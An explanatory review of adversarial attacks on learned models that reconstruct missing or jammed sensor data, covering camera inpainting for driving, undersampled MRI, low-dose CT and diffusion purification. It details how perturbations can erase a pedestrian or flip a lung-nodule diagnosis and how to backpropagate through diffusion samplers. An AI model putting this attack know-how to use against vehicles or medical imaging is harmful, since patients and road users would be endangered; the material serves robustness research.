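# Adversarial attacks on learned models that reconstruct missing or jammed sensor data

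## What is a learned reconstruction front end, and what can an attacker do to it?

A learned reconstruction front end is a model that replaces missing or corrupted sensor data before another model, called the downstream model, uses it. Data can be lost when mud covers a camera lens, a hostile laser floods a lidar (a scanner that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses), a hospital records only part of an MRI scan to save time, or a cell in a physics detector dies. The downstream model may be an object detector, a classifier or a controller, and is usually trained on complete data. The front end makes the data look complete by inferring the missing values from the measurements around them and from patterns in its own training data.

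An adversarial attack changes a model's input to make its output wrong. A reconstruction front end gives the attacker a second model to target. The front end is designed to make up part of its output, and the downstream model normally receives the made-up and measured parts as one image, with no marking to distinguish them.

### One scene, from lens to detector

Take a car that approaches a crossing while a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Somebody has smeared paint over part of the camera lens. Choudhry and Das (2026), in *REVIVE*, built a pipeline for this situation. One network decides whether the frame shows vandalism, another names the pattern of the blockage, and a third marks the blocked pixels. A repair step fills those pixels, and the object detector YOLOv8 then runs on the repaired frame. Clean frames skip the repair. Five symbols describe the chain:

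- x is the true scene, as a clean sensor would have recorded it.
- y is the measurement that the sensor actually delivers.
- M is the mask, with 1 where a measurement counts as good and 0 where the front end must fill it in. (Some papers, *REVIVE* among them, use the opposite sign.)
- R is the reconstruction model, and R(y, M) is the completed image.
- f is the downstream model.

The whole system is f(R(y, M)). The simplest measurement is y = M ⊙ x, where ⊙ multiplies value by value, so a missing value becomes zero. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (Raj and Esha, 2026) uses this form to fill in dead cells of a particle detector. Blur and turbulence mix pixels instead of deleting them. For those cases, *Restore What Matters* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses y = A(x) + e, where A is the distortion and e is noise.

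In the paint example, a segmentation network S estimates the mask M from the same frame y, so M = S(y) and the full system is f(R(y, S(y))). Any change to y can therefore change the mask too. Choudhry and Das report a mean intersection over union (the area that the estimated and true masks share, divided by the total area they cover) above 85%. That is good, but some painted pixels are still treated as measurements, and the score comes from blockages they drew themselves.

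### Which corruptions show where they are

Random dropout removes individual measurements, such as the reading from a dead pixel or a laser pulse that never returns. The operator can often tell which measurements are missing, either from a list of dead cells or because the sensor reports no value. But a zero can be ambiguous. If a roadside detector counts no cars, it may be broken or the lane may be empty.

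Jamming floods a sensor with signals that drown out its true measurements. A jammed lidar scan is plainly wrong as a whole, but the point cloud alone doesn't show which points are false, as Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) makes a related distinction in its training data. It uses a global mask, with one value for the whole frame, for faults such as sensor saturation, and a local mask for mud on a lens or a blocked wedge of a lidar scan.

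A local patch covers a bounded region of the image. It can be mud, tape or an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern that an attacker has optimised to mislead a model. Its pixels have ordinary values and no flag marks them as corrupted, so the system has to find the region before it can fill it.

A small perturbation spread over the input is not visible and leaves no missing region to fill in. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines the resulting adversarial example as an input that lies within a set distance of the original and that a person would still label correctly, but that the classifier labels differently. The defence is purification, which reconstructs the entire input in the hope of removing the perturbation.

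So dropout is the only one of the four that regularly comes with a usable mask. Unflagged corruption can do a lot of damage even without an attacker. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that combine a camera with a lidar while both sensors stayed connected, synchronised and calibrated. Simulated snow cut one detector's average precision for cars, a score out of 100, from 85.92 to 34.56. Small repair modules, which correct the detector's internal features but leave the detector unchanged, raised it to 54.70.

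A second sensor can also hide a problem, because fusing sensors compensates for bad data without identifying the sensor at fault, as Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. They take three terms from the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262: a fault is an abnormal condition, an error is a wrong value that results from it, and a failure is the end of the intended behaviour. A front end is meant to stop errors from becoming failures. In the example, the paint is the fault (in the loose sense that they allow), the wrong pixels are the error, and the missed pedestrian is the failure.

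### How a model fills the gap

The surviving measurements cannot settle what belongs in the gap. Raj and Esha show this with a line of linear algebra. Every image that agrees with the measurements has the form

M ⊙ y + (1 − M) ⊙ v,

where v can be anything. A road with a pedestrian behind the paint and an empty road behind the paint fit y equally well. Both have perfect data consistency, meaning agreement with the measurements actually taken. The choice between them comes from the model's prior, its learned sense of which images are likely, and models differ in how they apply one.

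An **autoencoder** has an encoder that compresses the damaged image into a much shorter list of numbers and a decoder that expands the list into a full image. Engineers train it by hiding parts of clean images and adjusting both halves until the output is close to the original. The list is too short to store every pixel, so it has to store regularities, such as how a kerb line continues, and the decoder uses these to fill the gap. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022) say in *RePaint* that most inpainting networks of the last decade use an encoder-decoder design. They add that training on pixel-wise and perceptual losses often just extends nearby texture into the hole, and that a network trained on one family of masks can generalise poorly to another. An attacker who can choose the shape of the blockage might be able to exploit that second weakness.

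A **U-Net** is an encoder-decoder with skip connections. The encoder shrinks the image in stages, the decoder enlarges it in matching stages, and the skip connections copy fine detail from each encoder stage to the corresponding decoder stage. This preserves sharp edges that a short code would lose, but it can also carry through fine detail that an attacker has added. A U-Net can fill the gap directly. Choudhry and Das use one to draw the mask, and Raj and Esha's diffusion model uses one to predict noise.

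**Diffusion model.** A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step. For training, engineers take a clean image x₀ and add noise. Raj and Esha give the noisy version at step t in closed form:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ε is random Gaussian noise. The number αₜ, slightly below 1, sets how much of the image survives step t, and ᾱₜ is the product of α₁ to αₜ. At the last step T almost nothing of the image remains. A network ε̂(xₜ, t) learns to predict the noise, with the squared difference between true and predicted noise as its training loss. To generate an image, the sampler begins with pure noise and repeats the reverse step from t = T down to 1:

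xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · [xₜ − ((1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ)) · ε̂(xₜ, t)] + σₜ · z

The bracket subtracts part of the predicted noise. The last term adds a little fresh noise z, scaled by σₜ, so two runs on the same damaged frame can fill it in differently.

Nothing so far refers to y. *RePaint* brings the measurements in at sampling time and leaves the trained network alone. At each step the sampler takes the good measurements, adds the amount of noise that belongs to that step, and pastes them over the model's own output:

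known part: kₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · y + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε

gap: gₜ₋₁ = the result of the reverse step above

combined: xₜ₋₁ = M ⊙ kₜ₋₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ gₜ₋₁

At the final step the added noise is zero, so the known pixels come out unchanged. If the mask marks false pixels as good, they also come out unchanged, after influencing the fill at every earlier step.

Pasting alone gives poor fills. Lugmayr and colleagues found that the model filled a hole in a picture of a dog with fur that had the right texture but made no sense as part of the animal, because the noise on the known pixels is added without regard to what the model has generated next to them. Their method, *RePaint*, adds noise again and repeats each step, and the benefit levels off at about ten repeats. The repeats take time. In Raj and Esha's tests, *RePaint* needed about 663 seconds per event for 50 samples, while a method that corrects the predicted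 clean image once per step needed 66. Choudhry and Das measured 8.6 seconds per frame for Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, but a camera running at 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each frame.

Purification uses the same noising and denoising without a mask. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) explains that light noise preserves the image but may leave the perturbation in place, while heavy noise suppresses the perturbation but may remove the details that identify the object.

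### The attacker's four choices

A threat model states what an attacker can do. For a system with a front end, four choices define it.

The perturbation budget limits what the attacker can change. For a spread-out perturbation δ, it is commonly a cap on every value, |δᵢ| ≤ k, called an ℓ∞ ball of radius k. For a patch, it is an area within which any value is allowed. Choudhry and Das let the attacker dirty one lens but not touch the software, the stored frames or the other sensors. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places a diffusion model between roadside sensors and a traffic-signal controller, and lets the attacker alter the numbers on their way to the controller. This requires access to the equipment, whereas putting paint on a lens takes no expertise.

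*What the attacker knows.* A white-box attacker has the models' parameters and gradients, and can use the gradients to calculate which way to change each pixel. A black-box attacker has neither. Li and colleagues consider a middle case, in which the attacker cannot see inside the controller but can query it and observe its actions or its estimates of how good those actions are.

The attacker may want to hide an object, so that the front end reconstructs empty road where there is a pedestrian, or to invent one, so that the car brakes unnecessarily. If f is a controller, the attacker may instead want to cause a bad action, such as giving a green light to an empty street.

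*Attacks differ in whether they adapt to the reconstruction.* Let L be a loss that grows as the system's output gets worse for the defender. An attacker who ignores the front end chooses δ to maximise L(f(y + δ)), and the defender then runs R on y + δ. An adaptive attacker maximises L(f(R(y + δ, S(y + δ)))), which includes both the reconstruction and the estimated mask. Random failures are not chosen to maximise L. Good results against dropout and against attacks computed on f alone don't measure how well a front end withstands an adaptive attack.

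Papers do not always use "adaptive" in this sense. Li and colleagues call two of their attacks adaptive, but the formulas show that these attacks optimise against the controller's policy and leave out the recovery model. Their results therefore belong with those for attacks that ignore the reconstruction. Wesego and Rooshenas describe the same problem in work on purification in general. They argue that published robustness has been overestimated because the attacks either did not differentiate through the purifier or did not account for its randomness.

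### Scores for images and scores for decisions

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the system still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. If it classifies 620 of 1,000 attacked images correctly, its robust accuracy is 62%. A better attack within the same budget can lower this figure, so it is an upper bound on the system's worst-case accuracy at that budget.

Detectors need a different score because they must find objects as well as name them. A detection counts as correct if the class is right and its box overlaps the true box enough, commonly with an intersection over union of at least 0.5. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises the precision-recall curve for one class, and mean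 average precision (mAP) averages it over all classes. mAP50 is mAP calculated with the 0.5 overlap threshold.

Reconstruction has its own metrics. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared pixel differences between R(y, M) and x. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses this error in decibels as PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX²/MSE), where MAX is the largest possible pixel value. A higher PSNR means a smaller error. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local structure and reaches 1 for identical images.

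All of these average over the whole frame, and a pedestrian occupies only a small part of it. Suppose a distant pedestrian fills 20 by 40 pixels of a 1280 by 720 image, and a front end replaces her with road that differs by 50 grey levels out of 255 but reconstructs every other pixel exactly. The mean squared error is about 2.2 and the PSNR about 45 dB, which indicates excellent image quality even though the pedestrian is missing.

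Choudhry and Das's measurements show the same gap between the two sorts of score, on 500 pairs of clean and blocked driving frames:

| Repair | SSIM | PSNR (dB) | Recall | mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.727 | 20.09 | 0.588 | 0.635 |
| Telea (extends nearby pixels inwards) | 0.849 | 26.03 | 0.607 | 0.622 |
| LaMa (learned inpainting network) | 0.845 | 26.42 | 0.667 | 0.680 |
| Stable Diffusion (400 frames only) | 0.731 | 18.90 | 0.339 | 0.162 |
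| Copy from an aligned clean frame | 0.988 | 52.82 | 0.967 | 0.979 |

Telea's method improved the image by nearly 6 dB but barely helped detection, and mAP50 fell slightly. LaMa had nearly the same SSIM and helped detection somewhat. With Stable Diffusion's repairs, the detector reported 603 correct objects and 566 false ones. No attacker had tuned anything to defeat the repair. The absolute numbers warrant some caution because the blockages were synthetic and the reference was YOLOv8's own output on the clean frame, not human labels.

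Guo and colleagues saw a milder version in a different task, recognising people in video shot through kilometres of turbulent air. Restoring the video first raised correct verifications from 62.6% to 63.5%, but lowered the share of searches with the right person in the top 20 from 87.2% to 86.5%. They attribute this to the restoration model relying on what faces usually look like, including their smoothness and symmetry, which can erase what distinguishes a particular face. Training restoration and recognition together, and skipping frames that needed no repair, turned a small average loss into a gain of about one percentage point.

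Aiming for realism instead of low error does not solve the problem. *Inverse problems with diffusion models* (2025) cites the perception-distortion trade-off, a formal result that no restoration method can maximize realism without losing some PSNR or SSIM. Realism, PSNR and SSIM are all defined without reference to f. If a front end has to choose between two plausible fills, one with a pedestrian and one without, either can score well on realism.

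## How can an attacker steer what the reconstruction fills in?

An attacker can alter measurements that the front end treats as good, get the front end to mask accurate measurements, or exploit a gap that several scenes would fit equally well. If paint on the lens hides all of a pedestrian except one shoe, the pixels showing the shoe are the only measurements that distinguish a road with a pedestrian from an empty road, and an accurate front end has to rely on them.

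If the attacker colours the pedestrian's visible shoe like the road, the front end fills the painted area with empty road. Changing those few visible pixels removes the rest of the pedestrian from the reconstruction. A shoe-shaped sticker beside the paint could instead make the front end add a pedestrian who isn't there.

The attacker can also make the mask network classify the shoe as paint without altering the shoe. Streaks of colour near the shoe might extend the masked area over it. The camera then records the shoe correctly, but the front end discards those pixels. Each entry of the mask M that changes from 1 to 0 removes a constraint on the reconstruction, so the set of scenes that agree with the remaining measurements can grow but can't shrink. We can't infer from this how easily an attacker could fool a real mask network.

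A changed mask can also do harm because a reconstruction network can depend on the sampling pattern it was trained with. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, gave five medical-imaging networks more measurements than they had received in training. Image quality fell for three, stagnated for one and improved for one. The experiment shows this dependence, but it added measurements and involved no attacker, so it is indirect evidence about forced masking.

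If the paint covers the shoe as well, both scenes produce the same frame. An attacker who knows what the model tends to fill in behind a blockage of that shape only has to put the paint in the right place.

### A fill-in small enough to check by hand

Take three sensors, a, b and c, each with mean zero and unit variance. Sensors a and b have a correlation of 0.99. Sensor c has a covariance of 0.6 with a and 0.5 with b. Sensor c has failed, and the front end estimates it from the other two. The best linear estimate has the weights w = Σ⁻¹k, where Σ is the covariance matrix of a and b, and k = (0.6, 0.5):

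w_a = (0.6 − 0.99 · 0.5) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.28

w_b = (0.5 − 0.99 · 0.6) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ −4.72

The mean squared error is 1 − wᵀk ≈ 0.196, so this estimate explains about 80% of the variance of c.

An error of +0.1 on a and −0.1 on b moves the estimate by 0.1 · (5.28 + 4.72) = 1.0, a full standard deviation of c. Equal errors of +0.1 on both sensors move it by only 0.055, so an attacker limited to an error of 0.1 per sensor gets 18 times the effect by choosing opposite signs. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 would typically move the estimate by about 0.7, so this front end is fragile even without an attacker.

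The large weights come from the difference a − b. Its variance is only 2 − 2 · 0.99 = 0.02, but its covariance with c is 0.1, so each unit of difference predicts 0.1/0.02 = 5 units of c. The difference alone explains half of the variance of c. Opposite errors of 0.1 in a and b change the difference by 0.2, more than its standard deviation of 0.14, while each reading on its own looks normal.

One remedy is to add 0.1 to the diagonal of Σ before inverting it, which has the same effect as training on readings with independent noise of variance 0.1. The weights shrink to about 0.72 and −0.19. The worst shift falls from 1.0 to 0.091, but the mean squared error on clean data rises from 0.196 to 0.610. The front end is now hard to steer because its output depends little on the faint difference that made it accurate.

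Forced masking has a similar effect. If the attacker forces sensor a to be masked, without falsifying any readings, the best remaining estimate is 0.5b, with a mean squared error of 0.75.

### The amplification limit

The trade-off in the linear example holds much more widely. Let A be the measurement process, so a scene x gives measurements Ax. For the painted lens, A keeps the visible pixels. For undersampled MRI, it keeps some of the image's spatial frequencies, which MRI researchers call k-space.

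Suppose that R reconstructs two scenes exactly, so R(Ax) = x and R(Ax′) = x′, and that their measurements differ by at most ε. Start from the measurements of x and add δ = Ax′ − Ax. This change is no larger than ε, and it moves the output all the way from x to x′. Therefore

‖R(Ax + δ) − R(Ax)‖ / ‖δ‖ = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖Ax′ − Ax‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ / ε.

If the two scenes have identical measurements, R would have to return two images for one input, so no method can recover both.

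Suppose that only the shoe of the 20-by-40-pixel pedestrian is visible, that it covers 20 pixels, and that she differs from the road by the same amount at every pixel. A front end that gets both scenes right must amplify the change in the shoe by at least √(800/20) ≈ 6.3, and this minimum rises as less of her is visible.

Antun and colleagues documented the instability in experiments, and *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) proved a general form of the limit. If R recovers both scenes only to within an error η, the bound becomes (‖x − x′‖ − 2η)/ε. This holds for any reconstruction method. The kernel is the set of image changes that leave the measurements unaffected. An MRI image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 values, and a scan that records a quarter of them leaves 49,152 dimensions unmeasured. With so many unmeasured dimensions, a training set can easily contain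 two images that differ clearly but have almost the same measurements.

Gottschling and colleagues trained a network to recover a medical image both with and without a small tumour. The tumour had a norm of 0.4 but changed the measurements by only 0.0056, so the network had to amplify that change roughly 70 times to recover it. Small perturbations of the measurements then made the tumour appear in the healthy image and disappear from the image that had it. A classical method was stable on the same measurements but didn't show the tumour at all.

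Enforcing data consistency doesn't remove the limit, because the limit applies even to a method that recovers both scenes exactly, and such a method already agrees with both sets of measurements.

Gottschling and colleagues also argue that harmful perturbations are not rare events. Because R is continuous, all perturbations within some ball around a harmful one do similar damage, and random noise has a nonzero chance of landing in that ball. But the general theorem doesn't give the ball's size, so the probability could be negligible. In their demonstration, they drew 100 random noise vectors and picked the worst result by eye, which contained a false dark area. Choosing the worst of 100 is a weak form of attack, so the demonstration gives little indication of how often a single scan would go wrong.

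### How far apart can the possible scenes be?

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) derives the limit from a measurement's feasible set, which is all the realistic scenes that could have produced it. If M₁ is the set of realistic scenes, the feasible set of y contains every x in M₁ for which y = Ax + e with noise ‖e‖ < ε. Let D be the distance between the two scenes in the feasible set that are farthest apart. Whichever image R returns, at least one of those two scenes is D/2 or more away from it.

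This distance also limits what an attacker can gain from the ambiguity. Iagaru and colleagues study "detail transfer", in which R receives measurements of x and returns x plus a false detail. They prove that if a method's outputs are always realistic and always agree with the measurements to within the noise, it can't transfer a detail larger than the worst-case kernel size, which is roughly the largest D over all measurements. A defender with a good sample of realistic scenes could therefore calculate in advance whether this limit rules out a false pedestrian. However, Iagaru and colleagues note that keeping diffusion models within the true data distribution, which the guarantee requires, is still an open problem.

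They also prove that a method cannot avoid false details that are small relative to D if it is too stable, or if it agrees with the measurements and returns a narrow enough range of answers.

Such details also appear in hospital scans without any attacker. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, a learned reconstruction product for faster MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts. In two patients the artefacts could have been mistaken for lesions, but other sequences from the same examinations ruled lesions out.

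### Are learned methods more fragile than classical ones?

The answer has been in dispute since Antun and colleagues tested six networks that reconstruct MRI and CT images. For each network, they searched for a small change to the original image that, once measured, would greatly change the reconstruction. Barely visible changes caused severe artefacts in the output of several networks. The same changes had little effect on classical methods, which assume that an image is sparse, meaning a few large coefficients describe most of it. Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning typically produces unstable reconstruction methods.

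They also inserted card symbols and letters to see which networks would preserve them. Ell 50, a network trained only on pictures of ellipses, erased them all. Deep MRI reproduced them clearly even though its training images had contained nothing similar. But it was among the networks that tiny perturbations damaged most.

The comparison with classical methods was uneven, because Antun and colleagues had computed every perturbation to fool a network. In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) also attacked their classical benchmark, total-variation minimisation. This method looks for the image that fits the measurements and has the least total change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. They wrote out its iterations as a long chain of operations to calculate gradients through it. They trained more than 25 networks, and in every scenario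 they found some at least as robust as total variation.

Genzel and colleagues trace part of the instability to training on noiseless measurements. When they trained an iterative network without added noise, its error grew sharply at about 15% adversarial noise, while the same network trained with noise remained robust. The linear example shows the same mechanism in two dimensions, although there robustness required giving up far more accuracy. They also ran total variation reconstruction on measurements perturbed to attack a network, and it produced the same false ellipses as the network. In that case the attack had put a real feature into the measurements, so any method that fit them closely would have shown it.

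In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) computed a separate attack for each of four methods and tested every attack on every method. The methods were a U-Net, the end-to-end variational network (E2E-VarNet, which alternates learned refinement with data-consistency steps), an untrained network and classical sparse reconstruction. They used ten knee images and a quarter of the usual measurements. Perturbations tailored to the U-Net had a fairly mild effect on the sparse method, as Antun and colleagues had found. But perturbations tailored to the sparse method damaged it badly and had only a mild effect on the U-Net, so the results from both groups can be right.

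Darestani and colleagues warn against ranking the methods by these results, because the attacks search numerically for the worst perturbation and may miss it by more for one method than for another. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), a review of the field, still found no conclusive evidence that learned methods are more sensitive to worst-case perturbations.

In CT results from the same period, a classical method withstood attack better than learned ones. Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery*, let an attacker change each measurement by up to 1% of the intensity range. Reconstruction quality fell from 31.6 to 25.2 dB for total variation, the classical method, and from 35.5 to 18.4 dB for a U-Net that cleans up a classical reconstruction. It fell from 35.7 to 9.5 dB for the learned primal-dual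 network, which was the most accurate on clean data. The largest amplification they observed was about 17 for total variation and 143 for the primal-dual network.

Their data show that the search missed the worst case. A single perturbation computed for 100 scans at once, with the same budget, did more damage on those scans than perturbations computed for each scan separately. It cut total variation to 22.9 dB and the primal-dual network to 7.2 dB. The search for each scan could always have used the shared perturbation, so it must have stopped too early. The networks' disadvantage is probably too large to be an artefact of the search, but the exact figures are not reliable as worst cases.

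A network can also look robust because its gradients are too small to guide an attack. *ALMA* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2025) studied autoencoders with layers that shrink changes in some directions almost to zero. Gradients passing back through these layers shrink too, so an ordinary attack stalls. An attack designed to change the intermediate layers' outputs as well as the final output did more damage to several modern autoencoders under the same limit on perturbation size. Those models reproduce complete images and don't fill gaps, but networks with similar layers could also look more robust than they are.

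### Attacks on undersampled MRI

Many early attacks tried to increase the error over the whole image. In an experiment that is now history, Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, aimed at the part a doctor would look at. They used knee scans from fastMRI, a public dataset, and boxes that mark injuries in those scans. With B as a map of the box, k as the k-space data, M as the sampling mask and X as the image from the full scan, the attack finds noise z that solves

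maximise ‖B ⊙ [R(M ⊙ (k + z)) − X]‖, subject to ‖zᵢ‖ ≤ η‖kᵢ‖ for each receiver coil i.

The first attack added noise with η up to 2.5%, a level similar to the thermal noise already in the data. The second only rotated the patient's image, by at most 5 degrees, and tested every angle in steps of 0.1 degrees. The targets were E2E-VarNet and a U-Net, given either a quarter or an eighth of the full measurements.

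E2E-VarNet gave better images throughout, but SSIM fell at about the same rate for both networks as the noise increased, so its data-consistency steps gave it no visible advantage against the attack. A senior radiologist looked at examples with 2% noise and an eighth of the measurements. In one knee, the full scan showed a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament. The attacked U-Net image showed a thickened ligament that a doctor could take for an acute injury, and the attacked E2E-VarNet image suggested an old tear. Genzel and colleagues had reported that the medically important centre of the knee stayed largely intact under attack, but their attack targeted the whole image. When Morshuis and colleagues also targeted the whole image, the injured region changed much less.

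Rotation did less damage than noise, which is unsurprising because the attacker controls only one number, the angle. Still, a rotation of −4.9 degrees blurred a ligament, and a patient could easily lie at that angle by accident. *On the Robustness of deep learning-based MRI Reconstruction to image transformations* (2022) likewise reports damage from small rotations, flips and cut-outs. Because of memory limits, Morshuis and colleagues used versions of both networks with half the usual channels and left the full-size models for later work.

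In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) attacked pretrained models by drawing a short white line in the middle of the normal reconstruction and searching for a perturbation that would make the network produce that line. One loss term matches the line inside its region, and another keeps the rest of the image unchanged. The attack takes 150 gradient steps and changes each k-space value by at most one millionth, in the units of the raw data. It needs no fully sampled scan, and the same method could insert any detail that an attacker can draw, such as a tear copied from another patient's knee.

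In the reported results, the input score compares the clean and attacked measurements after a plain inverse Fourier transform, and the output scores compare the reconstructions made from those measurements.

| Model and scans | Input PSNR (dB) | Output PSNR (dB) | Output SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, knee, one coil | 55.6 | 34.2 | 0.95 |
| U-Net, knee, several coils | 50.4 | 28.5 | 0.82 |
| U-Net, brain, several coils | 61.7 | 26.0 | 0.68 |
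| E2E-VarNet, knee, several coils | 50.7 | 31.7 | 0.93 |
| E2E-VarNet, brain, several coils | 60.1 | 41.7 | 0.98 |

The inputs are practically indistinguishable, but the outputs clearly differ. It is less certain how precisely the attacker controlled the difference. Buğday and colleagues report no success rate for the line itself. They treat a loss below about 10⁻⁸ as a sign of success, but the raw values are so small that even a poor match could give a loss that low. They also saw distortions far outside the target region, including false folds in the brain and changes to the shape of the knee joint. These distortions are dangerous because they look anatomically plausible, but the attacker didn't choose them. Buğday and colleagues suggest that ordinary noise could easily cause such hallucinations, but they tested only optimised perturbations, so the experiment doesn't establish that.

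They then tried to detect the attack by comparing each network's output with a total-variation reconstruction of the same data. The scores for clean and attacked scans overlapped almost completely, even though the attack was not designed to evade this check.

Saberi, Zhang and Akçakaya (2025), in *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI*, explain that when a network has data-consistency steps, most of the error from an attack ends up in the k-space lines that the scanner skipped. Those steps keep the output close to the recorded lines, which the attack has barely changed. They prove that the output's error on the recorded lines is at most a constant times the size of the perturbation, while no comparable bound applies to the skipped lines. They use this property to build a defence that searches for a nearby input without the inconsistency.

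Saberi and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker could inject perturbations like these into a hospital scanner, because the path from scanner to reconstruction is closed. Darestani and colleagues make the same point. The results matter mainly as worst-case tests. Saberi and colleagues did find one perturbation with a plausible physical cause. Electrical spikes from unstable power or poor room shielding add isolated impulses to k-space, and strong impulses leave a visible herringbone pattern. When Saberi and colleagues modelled weak impulses as an attack on a few k-space values, these also damaged learned reconstructions.

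### Localised attacks on low-dose CT

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and records a sinogram, a table of how much each beam has weakened. Using fewer or weaker beams reduces radiation but makes the image less certain. Gandikota and colleagues used simulated low-dose chest scans and attacked the small areas that contain lung nodules, which can be cancerous. Their results are also dated, and cover two classical methods and four networks.

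In the attack by Gandikota and colleagues, the attacker knows the reconstruction method completely. A separate classifier classifies the nodule in the reconstruction as malignant or benign, and the attacker changes the sinogram to reverse that classification. An ordinary classifier's output might change without any visible change in the image, so the researchers used one they had trained to withstand adversarial examples. The attack has to alter the nodule visibly to reverse this classifier's output. A smooth mask confines the perturbation to the part of the sinogram that corresponds to the nodule.

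The attack almost always reversed the judgement. A conference poster with the same title, by Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues (2023), reports how a 1% budget affects PSNR, in decibels. The last column measures data consistency by comparing the sinogram simulated from the reconstruction with the original.

| Method | Nodule area, clean → attacked | Rest of image, clean → attacked | Data consistency, clean → attacked |
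|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered back-projection (classical) | 31.5 → 22.3 | 30.9 → 30.8 | 33.8 → 33.8 |
| Total variation (classical) | 31.8 → 22.7 | 32.4 → 32.3 | 36.5 → 36.5 |
| U-Net after back-projection | 35.7 → 19.4 | 37.0 → 36.6 | 36.5 → 36.5 |
| iRadonMap (learns the inversion itself) | 34.1 → 18.9 | 35.3 → 35.1 | 36.1 → 36.0 |
| Learned primal-dual | 36.0 → 18.3 | 37.2 → 35.1 | 36.5 → 36.3 |
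| Learned gradient descent | 34.9 → 22.0 | 35.8 → 35.7 | 36.5 → 36.5 |

The networks lost 13 to 18 dB in the nodule area and the classical methods lost about 9 dB, so total variation's relative stability under attacks on the whole image didn't protect the nodule. Gandikota and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the problem, since images with a benign-looking nodule and images with a malignant-looking one can fit nearly the same sinogram, and a very small perturbation is enough to move the reconstruction from one to the other. The altered reconstruction fits the original measurements almost as well as the unattacked one, so it would pass a data-consistency check.

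## How is an attack adapted to the reconstruction, and how much robustness survives?

To adapt an attack to a reconstruction, the attacker backpropagates the downstream model's loss through the reconstruction to the sensor data. This was fairly easy for the MRI and CT networks, because each always returns the same image for the same scan. A diffusion model may run its network a hundred times per image and adds fresh noise as it goes, so its gradients need a lot of memory and change from run to run. Early evaluations used approximate gradients instead, and the robustness they reported shrank when other researchers computed the gradients properly.

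Most of the evidence comes from purification, especially DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022. DiffPure puts a pretrained diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. Researchers usually test it on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Wesego and Rooshenas report that, without a defence, a standard classifier gets 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images right and none of the attacked ones.

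### Fix the budget and attack the whole chain

A robust accuracy is hard to interpret without its attack budget. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ budget lets each colour value change by up to 8/255, or 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. An ℓ2 budget limits the total size of the change. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) reports that DiffPure's robust accuracy was 46.84% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 79.45% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, with the same classifier. The ℓ2 budget is much smaller, because changing all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

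The basic attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

δₙ₊₁ = clip[δₙ + α · sign(gₙ)], with gₙ = ∇ L(f(R(y + δₙ)))

The sign of the gradient gₙ gives the direction in which to change each value, α is the step size, and clip limits every entry of δ to between −k and k. For example, if k is 8 grey levels and the step size is 2, a change of 7 could grow to 9, and clip would reduce it to 8. The attacker also keeps each pixel within its valid range. If the front end estimates its own mask, the gradient must also pass through the mask network S.

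A widely used attack package can still be a weak test. AutoAttack is a set of four attacks that many papers use as their standard. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, about 17 points higher than under PGD with averaged gradients.

### Compute the gradient through every denoising step

By the chain rule, the attacker can pass the gradient back one denoising step at a time:

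gradient at xₜ = Jₜᵀ · (gradient at xₜ₋₁)

The Jacobian Jₜ lists how each output value of the step responds to each input value. Multiplying by its transpose requires the network's internal activations from that step, and the software normally stores the activations from all steps until the backward pass. Lee and Kim could fit 20 denoising steps into 40 GB of memory, while DiffPure uses about 100 steps.

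Checkpointing stores only the image passed from each step to the next. For 100 steps on a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 307,000 numbers, or 1.2 megabytes. Working backward from the last step, the attacker reruns each step from its stored image, uses the activations to compute that step's gradient, and then discards them. The gradient is exact, but the attacker has to run every step twice.

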